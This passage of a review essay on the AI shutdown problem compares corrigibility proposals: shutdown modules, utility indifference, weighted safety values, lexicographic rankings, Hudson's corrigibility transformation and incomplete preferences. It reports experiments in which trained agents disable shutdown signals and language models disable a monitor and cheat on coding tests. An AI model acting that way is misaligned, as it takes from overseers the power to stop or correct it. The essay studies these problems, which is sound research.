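Milli and colleagues also found a way to use this robot's behaviour as a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period. For each order, it works out which weights it would infer from that order alone, and whether it would then choose the action she ordered. If its features are right, it almost always should, because a maximum-likelihood robot follows any first order that some reasonable weights could explain. If too many orders fail the test, the robot keeps obeying for good. Otherwise it starts to act on its estimates.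 (The paper states the condition for this as "undominated" orders being rare, but the argument needs dominated orders, the ones that no weights can explain, to be rare.)

In simulations with a trial of ten orders, the test improved the robot's performance when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

The robot whose prior covers only the goals of moving a crate left or right would fail the test if someone told it to leave the crate alone. If nobody gives that order during the trial, it may pass. The test is also weak for robots that are missing very few features. In the simulated setting, a robot that lacks only one of the ten features can explain every order it receives.

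The test fails completely in Carey's example of a robot whose software merges two actions into one. Suppose a delivery robot doesn't distinguish stopping from slowing down, and slows down whenever it chooses the merged action for itself. During the trial, its owner gives it ten orders to stop. The robot carries out her orders directly, so it stops each time. But it records them as ten orders for the merged action. It finds that it would have chosen that action every time, so it passes the test. Once the trial ends, it makes its own choices and never stops again. The test compares the robot's choices with the robot's own record of her orders, so it can't reveal an error in the record.

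### A hard-coded shutdown

Carey's alternative is to have the software carry out any shutdown order automatically, whether or not the AI agrees. In the sign-error game, the best expected value the human could achieve was −1.05, because a faulty AI ignored her. With automatic shutdown, she can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the AI starts on the risky course anyway. She gets 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, and since 90% of the AIs work, her expected value is 0.9. She can raise it to 1.45 by ordering the risky action whenever θ is 0, close to the 1.5 she could expect without programming errors.

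The designer needs a module that recognises the order and overrides everything else. Carey hopes such a module could be small enough to verify rigorously, which nobody can do for a prior over everything people might want.

However, the AI knows that the module is there. Carey considers a version of the game in which the AI can avoid the states where the button works. The faulty AI thinks that finishing the risky course may be worth 54 and that the human occasionally orders a shutdown by mistake. If avoiding the button carries no penalty, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistaken order is enough reason for the AI to avoid it. The human's expected value then becomes negative again.

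Trained agents behave the same way. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, trained agents to cross a grid to a target, past a tile that usually sent a shutdown signal. A button elsewhere on the grid disabled the signal. When the software prevented agents from refusing the signal, 62.5% of them pressed the button.

Rewarding the AI for shutting down creates the opposite problem. If Carey's AI gets a reward of 100 for shutting down, it does so at once even when it works properly, and the human gets nothing. In another of Hudson's grids, agents picked fruit, and some of the fruit triggered a change to their goal. Agents that received a large bonus for accepting the change often ignored ripe fruit beside them and went after the fruit that triggered it.

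Carey then uses utility indifference, which sets the AI's reward for accepting shutdown equal to what it would expect to earn by carrying on. If going around the button lowers the AI's utility by 0.01, it accepts the shutdown and the human can again expect 0.9. If going around raises its utility by 0.01, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, it goes around and her expected value is negative. If the designer keeps the AI exactly indifferent, its choice is undefined. If it broke ties in her favour, it would defer whenever shutdown was possible, which would defeat the purpose of giving it any autonomy. Carey leaves this problem open.

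### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference part of what the AI values. Its utility has five components:

- Deference: 1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off
- Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works
- Truthfulness: 1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise
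- Caution: a penalty of up to 1 for side effects, measured by how far the action shifts a set of other quantities from where they would be if the AI did nothing
- Task: the ordinary utility of the outcome, between −B and B

The AI maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights α₁ to α₅ in decreasing order. The main theorem requires three gaps between the weights:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

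α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the size of the smallest side-effect penalty that has to outweigh the task. Suppose B is 1, c is 0.1, and the weights are 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1. If the AI acts at once instead of waiting, it loses 2 × 34 = 68 on deference. The most it could gain is 44 on truthfulness, 21 on caution and 2 on the task, which adds up to 67. It therefore waits, however sure it is that the action is good. (Switch access drops out of this sum if waiting leaves the switch intact.)

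The theorem covers a one-round game in which the human and the AI each see part of the situation. Under every optimal strategy, the AI proposes its action and waits, keeps the switch working, tells only the truth and avoids side effects, then does the task as well as it can within those limits. None of the three conditions involves the AI's prior over human goals or its model of human error, so a mistake in either can't stop the AI from deferring.

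The drawback is that the AI can't disobey even when disobedience would help. In the file-deletion game, always asking lowers the expected payoff from 1.75 to 1, unless the assistant can tell the user which code it has. A self-driving car with a toddler on board would have to wait for the toddler's approval. In the multi-round version, any action without approval is a failure, so a household robot built this way would ask before picking up each mug.

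Deference doesn't guarantee a good result either. Nayebi proves that an AI can be corrigible and still do harm on average, or be beneficial without being corrigible. Nayebi's proof that people benefit assumes that the human stops the AI whenever her information suggests she should, and that being off isn't harmful on average.

The components may also be inaccurate, particularly if the AI has to learn them. In the one-round game, the probability that the AI breaks a safety rule is at most a constant times the combined error in its utilities and planning. With the weights above, which add up to about 100, the constant is about 11, so the bound guarantees a probability below 1% only if the combined error is below 0.0009. Larger gaps between the weights allow a larger error. But the error in the utilities is measured as the largest error across all possible situations, so a single situation that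 the AI badly misjudges can void the guarantee.

Over several rounds, the gaps also have to exceed anything the AI could gain later by breaking a rule now. As printed, the multi-round theorem requires each gap to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor. One of the gaps can't exceed α₄, while the weights add up to more than 4.5α₄, so this condition can hold only if γ is below 0.1. The theorem therefore covers only an AI that values a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now.

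Benavoli and colleagues point out that no finite weight on obedience is large enough in every case. Suppose an AI gets a bonus of 15 for obeying a shutdown order, and each task it has left to do is worth 10. With one task left it obeys, but with two left it disobeys, because carrying on is worth 20. The bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks, and that number has no limit. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so the AI could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one.

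They recommend a lexicographic utility, under which the AI first compares its options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no number of completed tasks can outweigh one act of compliance.

The top rank has to depend on what the human ordered, favouring "off" if she ordered a shutdown and "on" if she didn't. An AI may fail to learn this from her choices. If the data don't record what she ordered, it will learn to prefer whichever state she chose more often, and will then either resist or seek shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the top rank and learning only the utility of the task.

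An absolute ranking works badly when probabilities are small. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an AI with "do not kill" at the top might refuse to drive, since every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown easier, because a shutdown order is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. But a similar problem remains, because if checking its receiver again makes the AI very slightly less likely to miss a shutdown order, no amount of useful work can outweigh another check. They leave open how to implement the ranking in a real system.

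### Rewarding an AI as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation can be applied to nearly any goal, including one that the AI inferred from a faulty prior. The designer first gives the AI a way to refuse shutdown orders and changes to its goal without losing anything. The AI then has no reason to put effort or resources into disabling a shutdown button.

The designer then changes the reward. For each action, the AI estimates how well it would achieve its original goal if it took that action and refused all orders. When it chooses an action, it receives the estimate for that action as its reward, plus a fixed bonus if it also chooses to accept orders. Rewards from later choices don't count.

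For example, suppose the target on Hudson's grid is worth 20 by the direct route, where a shutdown signal arrives 90% of the time. It is worth 16 by a detour to the button that disables the signal. With a bonus of 8, the AI compares these values:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse orders | 20 | 20 |
| Direct route, accept orders | 2 | 28 |
| Detour, refuse orders | 16 | 16 |
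| Detour, accept orders | 16 | 24 |

With its original goal, the AI takes the direct route and refuses to shut down. If it can't refuse, it makes the detour. With the transformed goal, it takes the direct route and accepts the order.

Hudson proves that this works for any goal that places no value on which goal the AI has. Every estimate assumes that the AI refuses, so its reward is the same whether or not orders would take effect, and it gains nothing by blocking them. The bonus is the same for every route, so it doesn't change which route is best. Until an order arrives, the AI therefore performs as well as it would have with the original goal. This performance result assumes that an action has the same effects whatever the AI's goal is.

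In the grid experiment, transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, nearly every run in which a signal arrived, compared with 6% for agents with ordinary training. Hudson also gave three language models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but this fell to 1% when the prompt gave them the transformed goal. With that goal, they still tried to cheat 92% of the time, so it made them accept being stopped without improving what they were trying to do.

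A transformed AI has no motive to disable its off switch, but it may do so as a side effect. Carey's AI would still take the button's parts, because reusing them gains it 0.01 even when it can refuse orders without penalty. Hudson therefore advises designers to make sure that disrupting the channel for orders leaves the AI at least slightly worse off. The AI must also predict what would happen if it refused orders, so Hudson lets agents refuse some of them early in training. The AI also doesn't ask before it acts, so it can do damage before anyone thinks of stopping it.

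### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes AI agents with incomplete preferences. (The incomplete preferences discussed earlier belonged to people who couldn't compare two options.) Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains that such an agent has a preference between two courses of events only if they last equally long.

Suppose an AI will earn 10 if someone shuts it down early and 50 if nobody does, and both are equally likely. By spending 1 on tampering with the shutdown button, it can cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10%. An ordinary agent does this, because its expected earnings rise from 30 to 45. Thornley's agent only compares runs of the same length. Tampering gives it 9 instead of 10 in a short run and 49 instead of 50 in a long one, so it leaves the button alone.

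Thornley's design is more robust than utility indifference, which failed when bypassing the button gained the AI 0.01. Thornley's agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, so adding 0.01 to a long run doesn't make the agent prefer it to a short one. But if the agent can outlast a shutdown without losing anything, its preferences don't rule that out.

Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better for people, and an agent of this kind can't take that into account. In 2026, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a grid while choosing the game's length at random. They scored each agent by how many coins it collected compared with the most possible for that length. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game, or 100 if it presses a button that extends the game. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 100. An agent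 that picks the length at random collects 50.5 on average and still gets a perfect score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Hudson also objects that these agents treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as if survival were certain. An agent that compares plans separately for each possible run length doesn't discount a length for being improbable. It may therefore keep preparing for a long run after an order that will almost certainly shut it down, which falls short of corrigibility.

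Thorstad also questions whether designers need such protection. Thornley's case rests on a theorem that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A dog may want to eat something it finds on a walk and still drop it when told to. An AI that receives an urgent shutdown request may likewise now prefer to stop, for the same reason as in the off-switch game.

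The reply works for an AI that can interpret the request in this way. Carey's faulty AI can't, because none of its hypotheses makes shutdown the best action. Thorstad answers that someone still has to show that future AIs will be this badly mistaken, and not just imperfectly aligned. That is a fair demand of anyone who predicts catastrophe, but a designer deciding whether to add a safeguard needs less proof, since even a small chance of such a mistake can justify a modest loss of performance.

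What the designer still has to specify correctly differs from one option to the next:

| Option | What the designer must get right |
|---|---|
| Extra uncertainty | How much uncertainty the evidence supports, which harms are possible, and how often people err |
| Maximum-likelihood estimates | The features people care about, the form of their errors, and a cap on the weights |
| Trial period of obedience | The list of actions, and a trial that includes the kinds of orders people will give later |
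| Hard-coded shutdown | A module that recognises the order and can override the AI, and an environment where avoiding the button doesn't pay |
| Weighted safety components | All five components, the gaps between their weights, and a supervisor who stops the AI when she should |
| Lexicographic ranking | What counts as a shutdown order and as complying with it, and a safe state for the AI to shut down into |
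| Corrigibility transformation | The channels for orders, a free way to refuse, accurate estimates of what refusing would achieve, and some cost to blocking the channels |
| Incomplete preferences | What counts as the length of a run, how the AI chooses between lengths, and some cost to resisting shutdown |

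## Whether the specification problem shrinks or moves

Assistance games were meant to spare designers from writing down what people want, but designers still have to get something right, usually a prior over human goals and a model of human mistakes. One view is that the specification problem has shrunk, because a good enough prior and human model are much easier to write than a good enough reward function. The opposing view is that the problem has only moved, because designers who would have written the wrong reward function are just as likely to write the wrong prior or human model.

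Whether the specification problem shrinks or moves depends partly on how well the AI has to perform. It is easier to build an AI that defers while people can still correct it than one that acts well on its own conclusions after it stops deferring.

### What the designer no longer has to know

Writing a prior requires less of the designer than writing a reward function, because the prior only has to include the person's goal among the possibilities. Suppose a goal consists of weights on ten features, with ten possible values for each weight, which makes ten billion possible goals. The designer has to choose all ten weights correctly to write the reward function, but can write a prior by listing the features and treating every combination of weights as equally likely. The AI then has to learn the weights from the human's orders. If each order picks one of ten actions, the AI needs at least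 ten orders to single out one goal, and usually many more.

Evidence can also correct a bad guess. Suppose the person in the office prefers paperclips, with θ = 0.75, but the designer thinks she prefers staples, with θ = 0.25. If the designer programs this guess in as the reward, the robot makes 90 staples, worth 22.5 to her, until someone reprograms it. Suppose the designer instead gives staples a prior probability of 99%, and the robot sees the person make two paperclips on three occasions. With β = 0.5, each occasion multiplies the odds on paperclips by 7.4, so their probability rises from 1% to 80%. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, worth 67.5 to her.

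This correction works only if the robot's model of the human is roughly right. A robot that assumed a β of 5 would need to see her make two paperclips 26 times before it switched. A robot that assumed she always picks the worse option would become more confident that she wanted staples each time she made paperclips.

Yudkowsky, who doubts that uncertainty alone will make an AI corrigible, accepts part of the argument that the specification problem shrinks. He thinks a rule for learning human values from evidence could be a much shorter program than one that spells out the values. With such a rule, designers could let an AI improve itself at any speed, and could make it cautious by telling it true facts, such as that the world is fragile. But a short program can still be hard to find. As of 2017, he knew of no formal proposal that had survived its first criticism.

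According to Christiano, Russell has a less demanding hope. Russell accepts that inferring goals may be hard in the limit, but expects cognitive science to keep up with AI, so that the best prior available at any given time is good enough. Christiano finds this plausible mainly as a brief stopgap, or if AI does much of the cognitive science.

Russell's plan requires designers to replace the AI's prior and its model of humans whenever they have better ones. But the AI would judge any replacement by the ones it already has. Yudkowsky argues that the AI would resist a change to its learning rule for the same reason an AI with a fixed reward resists a change to its reward. Designers who plan to keep improving the prior and model therefore need another way to keep the AI open to correction.

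### What the designer still has to know

We can easily describe a prior that includes every goal that a computer program can compute. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every program as a hypothesis, with each extra bit of length halving its weight, and we can read each program as a utility function. Nobody has the computing power to use this prior in full. A more basic problem is that the prior doesn't include the probabilities needed to learn from a person's choices. When Alice refuses a hotel, Bayes' rule requires the probability that she would refuse it under each utility function.

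In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong concludes that a prior over preferences is of little use, and that almost the entire problem lies in the rule for updating it. Someone still has to supply the assumptions under which a refusal counts as evidence about preferences. If Armstrong is right, most of the difficulty has moved into the human model.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to make the human model easier to write. The designer assumes that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, instead of listing their biases one by one. This assumption predicts many known biases and may predict others that nobody has listed. It also gives more weight to choices that people have thought about for longer, so it would favour Alice's morning answer over an impulsive late-night booking.

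One proposal is that a substantive assumption about which choices are mistakes might resolve the ambiguity between goals and mistakes, which a preference for simple explanations cannot. But if people sometimes reason their way into bad decisions, an AI that assumes reasoned choices are sound will infer the wrong goals from them.

Neth's claim that the right prior is presumably as hard to specify as the right reward is too strong for deference. If Alice errs 2% of the time, Rob asks her whenever the expected harm of a booking is more than about 2% of its expected benefit. Many priors meet this condition, including some that are badly wrong about her tastes. But the designer also has to make the AI uncertain about the right things. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only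 about the colour.

The condition must also hold for every action the AI might take, and keep holding as the AI learns. An AI that searches thousands of plans for the best one tends to pick a plan whose harm it has underestimated. Once the AI stops deferring, the outcome depends on its whole posterior, and Neth's claim is much closer to the truth.

Carey compares the assistance game with a small shutdown module rather than with a reward function. The off-switch theorems hold only if the whole prior and reward model contain no errors. Any approximations would also have to let the AI learn whatever matters in every future situation where its values might differ from people's.

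Suppose each part of a system has a 1% chance of a serious error, independently of the others. If safety depends on 100 parts, there is a 37% chance that all of them are sound, compared with 97% if it depends on three. This is a good reason to add a shutdown module, but it doesn't show that a prior is as hard to write as a reward function, since every part of a hand-written reward would also have to be sound. Carey thinks that a system with such a module could itself be described as an assistance game.

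Shah worries that assistance games have narrow safety margins. A slightly wrong human model might produce a slightly wrong reward function, and a powerful AI optimising that function could still cause a catastrophe. He isn't sure how likely this is, because people provide a lot of evidence that, for example, they don't want to be murdered.

Everyday behaviour is much weaker evidence about futures that nobody has experienced. Suppose a woman could in principle type a short program that would bring about a wonderful future, worth 1,000 to her. She has no idea what to type, so she makes a cup of tea, worth 1. If the AI assumes that she knows her options and is noisily rational with β at 100, it expects someone with those values to choose the tea about once in 22,000 times. It will therefore infer that she doesn't care much about that future. Shah's answer is that people can also say what they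 want, and that enough work on interpreting their words might lead to acceptable results. That would again be work on the human model.

### Whether it only restates the problem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced CIRL as "a formal definition of the value alignment problem". A definition can be useful without making the problem easier. Shah compares assistance games to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Shah calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want" and coherent extrapolated volition the English equivalent, because neither tells anyone how to build the AI. Christiano suggests that some critics of CIRL may have this in mind. If CIRL is a restatement of the problem, they should compare it with other statements, not with proposed solutions.

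Assistance games and the shutdown problem define success differently. An AI that ignores a mistaken shutdown order because it correctly judges that the person would be worse off if it shut down has done well in an assistance game but has failed the shutdown problem. Shah is comfortable with this. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents were dead, parents who serve the toddler's interests don't comply. But the analogy depends on the AI understanding people as well as parents understand a toddler, and the shutdown problem is meant for cases where it might not.

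The criticism that assistance games only restate the specification problem applies less well to the algorithms researchers have since built. The Minecraft assistant learned what players wanted and helped them. But these algorithms start from a finished specification. Lazarski and Fisac, for example, take the prior as given.

Designers might also give the AI less to infer. Christiano thinks it plausible that an AI could learn that people want to be able to correct it without learning everything else they value. *The Veto Variable* describes a mechanism he has proposed for this, in which training makes corrigibility stable by rewarding deference and penalising the AI for avoiding shutdown. The AI would then accept correction because it had learned to, and its uncertainty about people's other goals would add little to its deference.

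### People without a single utility function

An assistance game assumes that the person has a utility function, which implies that she either prefers one of any two options or values them equally. Decision theorists call this property completeness, and many philosophers doubt that people's preferences have it.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. He found neither option better. To test whether he considered them equal, we can imagine that he could contribute slightly more to the war effort than he had thought. If the options were equal, he would now prefer to fight. If he still has no preference, they are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

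Suppose the student chooses between pairs of these options many times, and tosses a coin when he can't compare them. An AI that assumes he is noisily rational, and sees each pair equally often, will settle on the utility function that fits his choices best:

| Choice | How often he picks the first option | How often the AI expects him to |
|---|---|---|
| Fight with the extra contribution, or fight without it | 100% | 82% |
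| Fight with the extra contribution, or stay | 50% | 68% |
| Fight without it, or stay | 50% | 32% |

The AI expects the human to make a mistake 18% of the time in the first choice, although he never does, so it has less reason to defer to him. More data would not help, because no utility function of this kind fits all three rows.

*The Specification Trap* argues that assuming a utility function moves the specification problem. Facts about what people choose don't establish what an AI ought to value. Estimating a utility function from those choices doesn't close this gap, because assuming the function is itself a judgement about values. The paper draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he was right, there are no correct weights on these values for an AI to discover.

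A minority of philosophers, known as epistemicists, think the student does have a ranking but doesn't know what it is. An assistance game could represent this view if it dropped the rule that the human knows her own goal. Wang disagrees with the epistemicists because the choice would still be hard if the student could predict exactly what each option would lead to. So the student isn't missing facts about the outcomes, though he might still be unsure how much he values them.

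The objection matters less for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation. But they think people can usually weigh cost against quality when they buy groceries or plan a trip, so Rob may do well enough scoring each option with a single number when he books hotels. This would work less well if Alice had to choose between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a richer country without political freedom.

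An AI could instead keep several utility functions and prefer an option only if it is at least as good by every standard and better by at least one. Wang points out that this rule doesn't identify hard choices. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake each do better by some standard, but nobody finds it hard to choose between them. *The Specification Trap* adds that the AI must still act, so it has to weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time.

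Benavoli and colleagues prove that, when people can say that two options are incomparable, no other move beats deferring to a rational human by every standard. This is weaker than the original theorem, which showed that deferring was the best move. Suppose Rob knows that a hotel is worth 3 to Alice for its comfort and −2 for its effect on the environment, and that she turns down anything that isn't better by both standards. If Rob asks, she will decline, which yields 0 and 0, while booking at once yields 3 and −2. Neither result is better by both standards, so Rob has no decisive reason to ask. Benavoli and colleagues say that an undecided robot takes no action, and this default is what makes Rob safe here. They also expect a robot to be less certain about several utility functions than about one, and so to defer more often.

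People can also work out what they value before they answer. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* proves a counterpart to Good's theorem, showing that refining one's values before a choice never lowers the expected result. A closer look at the options may reveal one that is better by every standard. If there is none, the person may form a new preference by deliberating, and the AI then has to learn a goal that did not exist when the game began.

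### Comparing the two tasks

| | Reward function | Prior and human model |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer writes down | The value of each outcome | The value of each outcome under every possible goal, the probability of each goal, and how a person with each goal behaves |
| What data can repair | Nothing, unless someone rewrites the reward | A prior that is wrong but includes the true goal, and poor predictions of behaviour |
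| What data cannot repair | Any error in the reward | A missing goal, or a wrong division of behaviour into goals and mistakes |
| How an error shows itself | The AI pursues the wrong goal from the start | The AI may seem to learn well, then explain away people's objections as mistakes |
| What it costs | Planning for one goal | Planning for many goals, modelling people, and taking up their time with questions |

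In principle, a designer has to specify more numbers for a prior and a human model than for a single reward function. In a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions, a reward function is a list of 10,000 numbers. With 100 possible goals, the designer needs a million. If the human also has 10 actions, the human model adds another million, one for each action in each state under each goal. Designers avoid most of this work by using formulas such as noisy rationality, which generates the whole human model from the rewards and β. This formula relies on an assumption about how people choose, which may be wrong.

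Designers can catch a mistaken prior more easily if they let the AI learn from recorded behaviour and inspect the goals it infers before it acts. They should still leave the AI some uncertainty about those goals, because they can't check them in every situation. Inspection is less useful when the inferred goals look reasonable and go wrong only in situations nobody thought to examine.

The extra computation is also substantial. Laidlaw and colleagues name two obstacles to larger assistance games: modelling users accurately and finding the best actions under uncertainty. But they expect assistance games to remove the incentives for deception that arise when people's ratings determine the reward. An assistant trained on ratings can gain by making bad work look good, while one rewarded for achieving the user's actual goal cannot.

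The specification problem probably shrinks for an assistant with a narrow job, because designers can list most of the relevant goals, a simple model of mistakes may be adequate, and users can correct what the assistant gets wrong. For an AI that will eventually act on its own conclusions about everything people value, most of the problem moves into the human model, which is the hardest part to correct with data.

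### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that anyone who wants to prove that AIs will defer faces a dilemma. Strong assumptions, such as exact Bayesian updating and perfect access to people's preferences, lead to interesting guarantees but may not hold for real AIs. Weak assumptions hold for more AIs but don't guarantee deference. Neth allows that some assumptions might be strong enough to guarantee deference and still hold for real AIs, but doubts that we know enough about future AIs to find them.

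Designers could reply that they needn't cover every possible AI, because they choose which ones to build. If giving extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes leads agents to avoid information, designers can build agents that don't weigh outcomes that way. Neth answers that many people give bad outcomes extra weight and may want an AI that acts for them to do the same. Designers also can't simply choose exact updating. Even approximating it is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

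A more modest reply is that AIs might nearly always defer, even without a guarantee. Neth sees no good reason to expect this, given how often people send misleading signals about what they want. Rare failures can also add up. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions a day and wrongly bypasses people in one out of 10,000 will do so about once every ten days, and a single irreversible action could cause a catastrophe.

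Designers could also check whether a particular AI meets the conditions for deference, rather than seek a guarantee for all AIs. Wängberg and colleagues argue that their five numbers are more useful for this than results that assume normally distributed beliefs and noisily rational humans, assumptions they consider unrealistic. Designers would have to measure the numbers for each kind of decision, and again as the AI learns. This is feasible for an agent that calculates with explicit probabilities, but much harder for a language model, which may not use them.

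*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses weighted safety components, which remove the strong assumption that the prior over human goals is right. But the proof still assumes that the AI maximises the weighted sum of these components, at least approximately. If training produces an AI that does something else, the guarantee doesn't apply, however carefully the designers chose the components.
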